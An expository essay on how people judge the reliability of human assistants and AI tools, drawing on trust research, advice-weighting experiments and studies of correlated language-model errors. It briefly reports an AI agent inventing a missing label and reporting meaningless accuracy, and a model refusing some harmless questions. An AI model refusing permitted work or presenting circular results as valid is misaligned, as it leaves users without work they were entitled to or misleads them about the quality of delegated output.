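# Calibrated trust in delegated work: how people judge the reliability of human assistants and AI tools

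## What it means to delegate work and grade its reliability

Delegating means handing a task to another agent, either a person or a machine, and using the result, with or without checking it. For example, a manager may need a summary of a market the company might enter, a spreadsheet projecting the costs, and a legal memo on whether the company needs a licence there, all before a meeting. A human assistant produces all three. The manager then gives the same requests to a language model and gets three more documents within minutes. The manager has no time to redo the work and knows too little law to judge either memo by reading it. The manager therefore has to estimate how likely each agent was to get each task right, and decide how much to risk on that estimate.

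A language model is a program that a developer trains on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, and then trains further to answer requests. This training makes its prose fluent whether or not the content is right, so good writing in the model's memo is only weak evidence that the memo states the law correctly.

Errors can also be hard to see in work that looks more technical than prose. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent (here, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps) to build a tool predicting which employees would quit. The dataset had no record of who had quit, as stated in the brief. In pilot runs, the agent, given only the brief, made up a "quit" label from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data, so its reported accuracy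 of around 90% or higher was meaningless. Fifteen participants handed in a notebook with a working model, and 11 of those notebooks contained this circular error, though nothing in their appearance revealed it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the error may be rarer now.

### Trust and reliance

The kind of trust that matters most for delegation is a person's expectation that an agent will do a given task well. Reliance is whether the person then accepts the result, adjusts it, checks it or throws it out.

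*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the classic account of trust at work, makes a similar distinction between being willing to take a risk and taking it. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. A supervisor takes on risk only when they actually let an employee handle an important account. In the model, people take that step when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation, so the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. The manager might rate the market summary and the legal memo both 90% reliable, yet forward the summary unread and send the memo to a lawyer, because operating without a licence would do far more harm than a wrong market share figure.

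Researchers who study machines arrived at the same distinction. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review covering autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

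People also rely on things they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who believed teaching assistants had expertise but mostly avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students described AI as error-prone but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and they could ask it questions without being judged. Eight self-reports are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they show that people can rely heavily on something without trusting it much. Ma and colleagues observed behaviour directly, and in their small sample, people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

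*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. This makes much of the research harder to interpret than it looks. If a manager forwards an AI's memo because a meeting starts in five minutes, the count goes up even though the manager's trust has not changed.

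### Ability and motive

Mayer and colleagues traced trust in a colleague to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence (goodwill toward the person doing the trusting, beyond self-interest) and integrity (holding to principles that person accepts). Benevolence and integrity concern motives, and either can be high while ability is low. An honest assistant may never have read a licensing statute, and a manager who knows an assistant is honest still knows nothing about the assistant's formulas. Conversely, an assistant who is excellent with spreadsheets may skew the projections toward what the manager hopes to see.

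Lee and See proposed a parallel set of grounds for trusting machines: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The parallel is weakest for purpose, because the kind of automation they reviewed has no intentions of its own and any goodwill must be its designers'. People still readily attribute motives to a machine that talks. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting by choice, which excludes their example of a farmer who plants a crop and takes a risk on the rain.

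Some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, and cannot trust it, because real trust needs a partner capable of goodwill or commitment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe this objection in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whatever the right analysis of the concept. The objection concerns trust in the moral sense. It doesn't affect how a manager judges reliability, since a manager can expect a model's spreadsheet to be right, and be mistaken about that, without supposing that the model means well.

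However, the two senses get mixed up in the data. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust (whether a system will do the job) from moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere), and they note that a widely used questionnaire combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale. Someone who thinks a model is accurate but dislikes the company behind it could get the same middling score as someone who likes the company but doubts the model, even though they disagree about whether the model can do the work they would delegate to it.

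There is some evidence that people delegate differently to humans and machines even when performance is identical. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, while others believed they were delegating to another operator, who was in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, delegation also depended on how participants thought others saw them: those who thought they came across as less trustworthy handed over control more often. The experimenters suggested that operators may feel able to share responsibility with a colleague but not with a controller. Lee and See call the overall difference slight, and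 a pump controller is very different from a language model. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely asked people how far they would trust an AI agent and a human worker with the same activity.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a manager receives 100 legal memos over a year, gives each an 80% chance of being right, and 80 turn out to be right. The manager is perfectly calibrated, because calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. But these estimates don't help the manager decide which memos to trust, because all 100 memos got the same estimate. Telling the good memos from the bad ones requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

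Now suppose a colleague reads the same 100 memos. The colleague gives 75 of them a 96% chance of being right, and 72 are. The other 25 get a 32% chance, and 8 are right. The colleague is calibrated too, and the total number right is still 80. But if there is time to check only 25 memos, the colleague checks the doubtful 25 and finds 17 of the 20 errors. The manager, picking 25 at random, finds about 5. Discrimination lets a person use limited checking time on the work most likely to be wrong.

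Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Someone who rates every correct memo 99% likely to be right and every wrong one 90% has ranked them perfectly, but none of the memos rated 90% are right. A person who trusted those numbers would accept every memo.

In these examples, "confidence" means the confidence of the person reading the memo. A language model also has an internal confidence in its answers, and the difference between the two is called the calibration gap.

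Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which discusses handing tasks to AI agents, uses the term in much the same way. Lee and See's closest term to discrimination is "resolution", which describes how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. With poor resolution, large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust.

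Discrimination is also central to how researchers now define good reliance on AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and adopted a definition under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well but still fail this standard, because they are merely complying. That seems right as a description of the person's skill, but less obviously right as a criticism of their decision. If the manager cannot tell good memos from bad and has no time to check, accepting all 100 yields 80 good ones, and rejecting some at random only loses good memos along with bad. Accepting the 20 bad memos is over-reliance by this definition,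 but it does not show that the manager expected too much, since the manager expected 80 good memos.

### Over-trust and under-trust, task by task

Over-trust means expecting an agent to be more reliable at a task than it is, and under-trust means expecting it to be less reliable. Lee and See give examples of the harm each can cause. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

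The words "on the task" matter a good deal. Here are some invented success rates for the manager's two helpers, assuming equal numbers of each kind of document:

| Task | Human assistant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Market summary | 80% | 95% |
| Spreadsheet | 85% | 80% |
| Legal memo | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

A manager who grades both the assistant and the model at 75% on every kind of task is right about each one's average, but under-trusts the model's summaries by 20 points and over-trusts its legal memos by 25. With equal grades, the manager also can't see a reason to choose one helper over the other for any task. Giving the summaries to the model and the rest to the assistant would raise the average success rate from 75% to 80%, even if neither helper improved.

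Mayer and colleagues argued that trust in a person depends on the task. In their example, others trust a technical specialist with analysis but not with the first approach to an important customer, so the question "Do you trust them?" needs the follow-up "trust them to do what?" Everett and colleagues ask the same question about AI, where one also has to ask which system. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that follows the capability of each function instead of the system as a whole, and "temporal specificity" for trust that keeps up as capability changes with the situation or over time.

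*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, reports that they set their trust separately for each task. They seemed to hold back when an action could not be undone and when other people would see it. In Mayer and colleagues' model, those are features of the risk. A student might think an agent is as likely to get a sent email right as a private draft, and still let it handle only the draft. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that students relied on the agent selectively than that they judged its abilities accurately.

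### The advice experiment

To put a number on reliance, psychologists use a simple procedure known as the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a final answer. The adviser may be a person or an algorithm. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the adviser that the judge moves:

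weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The manager might first estimate the market at 100 million dollars, hear 150 million from the adviser, and settle on 120 million. The manager has then moved 20 million out of a possible 50 million, which gives the advice a weight of 40%. The weight would be 0% if the manager ignored the advice and 100% if the manager adopted it outright.

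Whether 40% is too little depends on who is advising. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the final answer most accurate is

best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

where "error" is the typical size of a miss (its standard deviation). For two equally good estimators this comes to 50%, a plain average. If the manager typically misses by 20 million and the adviser by 10, it is 400/500, or 80%, and a manager who moves 40% of the way is giving up accuracy. In practice people in these experiments tend to move only about 30% of the way, which is too little whenever the adviser is at least as good as they are.

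Without a first estimate, a researcher who sees the judge and the adviser agree cannot tell whether the judge took the advice or already had the same answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step design that asked for this estimate. When the advice happens to equal the first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight cannot be computed, even if the agreement made the judge much more confident. The weight also measures reliance but not the reason for it. A judge may move a long way because the adviser seems excellent, or because the judge's own first number was a wild guess.

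The procedure also fits some kinds of delegated work better than others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consultation, where a person takes suggestions and keeps the decision, from delegation, where the person lets the agent's output stand. The advice experiment is closer to consultation. The manager can roughly estimate the market's size before opening the summary, but has no first draft of the legal memo to compare with the delegated one. For work like that, experimenters usually record only whether the person accepts the output or does the task alone.

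## What evidence a non-expert has about a person and about a language model

Suppose the assistant's legal memo says the company needs a licence and the model's memo says it does not. The manager knows too little law to settle the question, but can still have grounds for choosing between the memos. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without holding any evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that somebody else does. Knowing that the assistant spent two days reading the licensing statute shows the manager that the assistant is in a position to know, though it adds nothing to the legal case for a licence. Hardwig concluded that laypeople should usually defer to experts, because anyone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He noted that experts defer too, giving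 the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

On this account, deferring to an expert makes sense because the expert has done the necessary inquiry. It is harder to establish that a language model has done so. A model can find the statute and quote it in a memo, or it can write the memo from what it learned in training, and the two memos may read alike. The manager can still ask whether the process that produced the memo usually gets such questions right, even if the model has no reasons of its own.

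Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five sources of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Goldman thought these could sometimes justify choosing one expert over the other, though the choice would often be shaky. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and, as its title suggests, proposes giving up on the problem. Goldman meant all five sources for judging people, and some carry over to language models much better than others.

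### Arguments

The manager can verify some statements in a memo, such as a description of the company's business or a claim that the statute contains a certain section. Goldman calls these statements exoteric. Only someone with legal training can tell whether an exemption in that section covers the company, so a statement about that is esoteric. Mistakes in the exoteric statements count against a human assistant and a model alike.

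Because a novice cannot check much of an expert's argument, they usually have to judge the way the expert argues. If the human assistant can answer every point in the model's memo, and the model can answer none of the assistant's points, that is some sign the assistant knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce those too.

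Even these signs are much less useful for judging a model. A human assistant who has not read the statute will often hesitate or stay vague, but a model's prose is fluent either way. A model will also produce a rebuttal to almost any objection on request, so a rebuttal is weak evidence that its original answer was right.

Detailed working is better evidence, but it can also mislead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 current models short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In 132 failures, the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of those, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 failures came from the smallest models, so the problem matters less to someone using a leading model.

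### Agreement

The manager could ask for more opinions. Goldman's warning here is the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. A second opinion is evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Its value is the ratio

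P(second says yes | first says yes and is right) / P(second says yes | first says yes and is wrong)

Suppose a manager starts at 50:50 on whether the company needs a licence, and each of two advisers gets such questions right 80% of the time. One "yes" takes the manager to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the advisers' errors are independent, the second "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the manager should be 94% sure. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, the odds don't change and the manager should stay at 80%. If the second adviser is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, then 80% accuracy overall means being right 87.5% of the time when the first is right. The second "yes" then multiplies the odds by 0.875/0.5, or 1.75, and the manager should be about 88% sure.

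Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

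*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same in law. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The formula for a panel of *k* judges is

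effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

People share errors too. Goldman points out that two experts in one field have often learned from the same third expert, so a novice can't assume they are independent. There is weaker evidence on how much more models' errors overlap than people's. Kohli estimated that human panels carry roughly twice as many effective votes as the models. However, that study defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so the human majority could never be wrong, which must have inflated the figure for human panels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found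 a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models that are now dated, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 probably reflects weak forecasting, because two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question will always miss in the same direction. The gap between models and people is probably real, but neither study measures its size well.

Choosing two models from different companies may do little to prevent both from accepting the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims. In one analysis, which read the models' verdicts from their internal states, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they jointly accepted almost as many of the false claims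 (8.9% against 9.8%). A second way of reading the internal states showed no benefit from using different families.

Larger panels of models are also limited. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those. Some of the 17 problems may be faulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists faulty questions as one possible cause of shared errors, along with shared biases from training and common misconceptions.

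Goldman's analysis also suggests that a second lawyer's opinion is worth having when that lawyer reaches it independently or looks hard for flaws in the first lawyer's reasoning. By the same logic, a human lawyer's opinion on a model's memo should add more than another model's would, although Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models do better.

### Credentials and appraisals

The manager can infer from a law degree that people who know the field examined the assistant and were satisfied. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement with the experts who award them. Credentials also support an inference well beyond the exam, because examiners who test a small part of the subject can assume that a candidate who does well has studied the rest and would notice if a client had left out something essential.

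How easy people find a task is a poor guide to whether a language model will get it right. Models now do very well in exams, and in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models scored 97–99% on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. But exams for people leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do, and a model may be unable to do some of it. The agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment could write the code for a predictive model, yet it made up the data identified in the brief as missing.

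An exam score is also an average over single attempts, so it can hide differences in consistency. Kelly and colleagues wrote each task in four closely related versions and measured how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed the stricter test on 92.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between the models was under 7 points on single attempts but 29 points on the stricter test. A small part of the 29-point gap came from Claude refusing to answer some harmless questions.

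A model's training data may also have included the exam questions. Spiro's three models forecast events that had already happened, and on 27.1% of the questions all three were right and extremely confident, which Spiro took as a sign that they had probably seen the outcome. Examiners take care to prevent human candidates from cheating by seeing the questions in advance.

This suggests that an exam score predicts a person's work better than a model's, but the conclusion is inferred from how exams are designed. Testing it would take a study that compared how well people and models with the same scores did the same job.

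Appraisals by other experts, unlike tests with known answers, again raise the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that they shared, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. So a manager who asks a second model to grade the first one's memo should expect it to miss many of the errors that matter.

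### Interests and carelessness

An assistant may skew figures to please the manager, or claim to have read a statute they only skimmed. Evidence of a motive to mislead can be decisive for a novice. Hardwig notes that bias matters less among experts, who can test each other's arguments, than it does to a layperson, who has to take the argument on trust. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay to study the drugs most likely to work, but a reader who knew only the funding source would still have useful evidence.

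A person's motives can also be a reason to trust them. The assistant wants to keep the job and a good name, and a serious legal mistake would threaten both, so the manager can expect extra care with the memo. But concern for reputation can also lead an expert to deny a mistake to protect a claim to special competence, which Hardwig gives as one ground for refusing to defer.

A language model has no salary or career. This removes several reasons to suspect it, but also the main reason to expect extra care when the stakes are high. Its developer has a reputation and a commercial interest, but loses little from one bad memo in one office and gains when users like an answer, whether or not it is right.

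A language model can be biased even without a personal motive. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was harder for a novice to deal with than an individual's, because the colleagues one might ask for a second opinion have it too. Spiro's models shared a bias in this way. All three overestimated how often the answer to a forecasting question would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

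The same suspicion applies to whoever publishes the test scores. Kelly and colleagues work at Google and tested its models alongside those of its competitors. They ranked two OpenAI models first, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Trust or mere reliance

The objection that people cannot really trust a machine rests on this difference in motive. The modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which distinguishes trust from reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and so risking betrayal, not just disappointment. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he overslept one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill toward them.

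Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this kind of view to AI. Ryan argued that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings toward its users and cannot answer for what it does. Calling it trustworthy, Ryan added, draws attention away from the people who build and deploy it, who can answer for it. This view seems right about responsibility. If the model's memo is wrong and the company breaks the law, the manager can blame only the developer and whoever chose to use the memo.

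C. Thi Nguyen makes the best opposing case in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), rejecting Baier's starting point and arguing that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its part. A climber trusts a rope in this sense, and someone who looks up every fact on a phone without questioning the answers trusts the phone. On this view, trust in a model is real and potentially dangerous because the person has stopped checking.

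The dispute is partly about evidence. Goodwill extends to situations nobody planned for, so an assistant who cares about the company may warn the manager about a tax problem that the request never mentioned. Someone who thinks machines can earn trust might reply that a developer can train a model to give such warnings, and that users can count how often it does. If it gives them reliably, the manager has as much reason to expect a warning from the model as from the assistant, whatever we call that expectation. This reply holds only for situations similar to those users have counted, and goodwill is most valuable in other situations.

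### Past record

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who could judge an expert's answers would not need the expert. Goldman answers that a claim only experts can judge now (an esoteric claim) can become one that anyone can check later (an exoteric claim). Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, the manager cannot judge the memo now but can read the regulator's decision six months later. An assistant whose memos have matched the regulator's decisions ten times has shown some expertise, even to someone who knows no law.

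Relying on a record like that assumes that the agent who earned it will also do the next task. A human assistant changes slowly, usually for the better, but a model can change overnight. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone who had built up a record of the older model was getting answers from a different one.

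Updates often help, but more on some kinds of task than others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the strict consistency test on 49.7% of tasks, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 73.7%. The rate doubled on tasks involving pictures, from 30.5% to 62.4%, but rose only from 81.5% to 83.3% on reasoning and language tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who used the model for legal memos would have had little reason to trust the new version more, while someone who used it to read charts would have trusted it too little if they relied on the old version's record. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed on 35.3% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at the highest setting, so even a record for one exact version may not apply at a different setting.

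A language model's record can also be a weaker guide to its accuracy when the request changes slightly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Leading models have become much steadier on some tasks. On the LSAT, GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each varied by no more than two points whether the models got no instructions, a request to act as an expert or a fixed answer format.

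In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the top 20 genes from a table of data. For some models, two prompts that meant nearly the same thing produced lists with hardly any genes in common, even though each prompt produced almost the same list every time it was repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain some of the change. Still, a manager who repeats one request ten times and gets ten matching answers can't assume that a slightly reworded request would get the same answer.

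Kelly and colleagues used four versions of each task, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture but not the underlying task. When one of the 12 best models failed any version of a task, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble. These results probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

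One large advantage of a model is that anyone can test it on the same task as many times as they like. Kelly and colleagues ran each model 3,264 times. Chen's reported experiments, covering 67 models, cost about $270 in total. Short records prove little. If a human assistant gets 20 memos out of 20 right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 correct answers out of 3,000, the limit is 0.1% for tasks of the same kind. Nobody can collect a record like that for a human assistant, who would tire, learn from the early questions and remember the answers.

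Testing also makes models look worse than people in a misleading way, because it reveals inconsistency in models that nobody has measured in people. In Kelly and colleagues' study, four people tried the original version of each task once, and on the tasks in the final set, they were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models beat that on single attempts, even though the researchers had chosen questions that models got wrong and dropped those that too many people missed. Nobody knows how often the same four people would have succeeded on four versions of each task, four times each.

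Test results for a model are also useful to more people than a former employer's reference for one assistant, because a published test applies to every copy of the model with the same version and settings. The manager can also spend an afternoon testing the model privately on 50 licensing questions, with the wording varied, that the regulator has already decided, preferably after the model's training ended. If the model got all 50 right, its error rate on such questions would probably be below 6%. The manager could repeat the test after each update.

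## What people expect before they have seen any results

Most people who delegate a task for the first time have no record of the adviser's results. They have only a description of the adviser, their own ideas about the task, and their existing opinions of machines. Researchers study these first expectations by varying what they tell participants about an adviser and withholding feedback on whether the advice was right.

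### How good the adviser sounds

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets from advice experiments, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way toward the advice, somewhat more than the 30% that researchers often quote. What they had heard about the adviser's quality best predicted how far they moved. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser was described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the adviser was described as high in quality, such as an expert.

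These differences are small. Rearranging the formula for the best weight shows how accurate an adviser would have to be to deserve a given weight:

adviser's error / own error = √((1 − weight) / weight)

Giving an adviser's estimate a weight of 48% is right if the adviser's typical error is 4% larger than one's own. A weight of 37% is right if the error is 30% larger, and 32% if it is 46% larger. On average, then, people treated even the advisers with the best descriptions as slightly worse than themselves. Individuals may have thought quite differently, since the average would also be 48% if half the people adopted the advice outright and the other half nearly ignored it.

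People gave an unknown adviser little more credit than a poor one (37% against 32%). Bailey and colleagues treat these two figures as indistinguishable, although one of their models found a difference. They suggest that people worry more about bad advice than they hope for good advice. Adjusting for possible unpublished studies lowers the three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%.

When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The search for studies ended in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so these figures are a baseline for advice in general, not for language models.

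### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people respond differently to the same advice when it is attributed to an algorithm rather than to people. The researchers asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, showed everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight), and let them revise their estimates. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate from people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged 415 people's estimates and averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first estimate to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

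The same thing happened when participants forecast songs' positions in the charts (37% against 21%) and when they guessed how much one stranger would like another (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers in judgement and decision-making tried to predict the second result, they expected participants to favour human advice by 14 percentage points on average, but participants favoured the algorithm by about 12.

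Logg and colleagues also let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus pay. 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. But the researchers had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, so we can't separate the effect of the label "algorithm" from that of the flattering description.

Even the bare labels may influence people by suggesting quality. "Another participant" sounds like someone no better informed than oneself. When the researchers asked people to define an algorithm, 42% mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation, the most common kind of answer. Someone who thinks of an algorithm this way might reasonably expect it to estimate a number better than a stranger would, but that expectation wouldn't obviously extend to a legal memo.

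Preferring an algorithm to a person is also different from relying on it enough. In a follow-up with 671 people, some participants received the estimate of one person picked at random from 314, while others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. If the 314 people's errors are independent and equally large, the error of their average is 1/√314 of one person's error, and the best weight is

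314 / (314 + 1) = 99.7%

Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 34%, when about 100% would have been best, and the single person 24%, when 50% would have been best. They therefore showed algorithm appreciation, but fell short of the best weight by about 66 points for the algorithm and 26 points for the person. Members of real crowds share some errors, which lowers the best weight for the crowd's average, but probably not to anywhere near 34%.

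### Where people prefer a human

*Algorithm aversion*, a well-known 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, was about people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, so it doesn't contradict these results, though it may seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that the paper's participants who had seen no results chose the algorithm at least as often as the human.

Other studies do find aversion to algorithms from the start. Logg and colleagues cite two. In one, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to a computer's. In the other, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's, though the doctor's expertise may explain part of the difference. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. Many moved toward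 the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain the disagreement with a meta-analysis of 163 studies, covering 82,078 participants and 93 decision contexts, such as diagnosing cancer. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than humans at the task in each context, and whether the task seemed to need personal treatment. The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive number means people favoured AI.

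People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. In all other cases, they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means the average response to AI was more favourable than about 61% of responses to humans. A *d* of −0.50 means it was less favourable than about 69% of them.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting, but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films. AI has done at least as well as people at both of the latter tasks, but people want someone to take account of their own case. Whether a task seems personal also depends on a person's role in it. A recruiter may see sorting CVs as routine work, while an applicant wants a human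 to read theirs. This could explain why participants in Logg and colleagues' matchmaking study were happy to follow an algorithm, since they were predicting how two strangers would get on, not looking for a date themselves.

The manager's legal memo is a mixed case. The licensing statute is the same for everyone, but a manager who thinks the company is unusual may feel that only a person could understand its position. If the model handles unusual companies just as well, that feeling could lead the manager to trust it too little.

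The framework has some weaknesses. Coders' ratings were used in place of the original participants' views, and the tasks being compared vary in many other ways. One check in the supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper split the contexts at the median on AI's perceived capability and on the need for personal treatment. The group with capable AI and little need for personal treatment averaged 0.20, but the researchers estimated that 80% of such studies would fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new one could easily find aversion. Where AI seemed less capable, the preference for humans was no stronger in tasks that called for personal treatment (−0.40) than in tasks that didn't (−0.70). Ratings of how analytical and how emotional the tasks were did not predict appreciation, which counts against the simpler explanation that people like AI for logical tasks and dislike it for emotional ones.

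The newest studies in Qin and colleagues' collection date from 2022, so participants had not used ChatGPT. Many of the studies concerned robots, hiring software or recommendation systems. People using a language model can get questions about their situation and replies that fit the details, which may weaken the belief that a machine treats everyone alike.

### Changes over time

The preference for humans is smaller when averaged over all kinds of tasks. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 consumers over two decades and found an average *d* of −0.21. The aversion to AI shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when researchers asked about competence or performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments exaggerated it.

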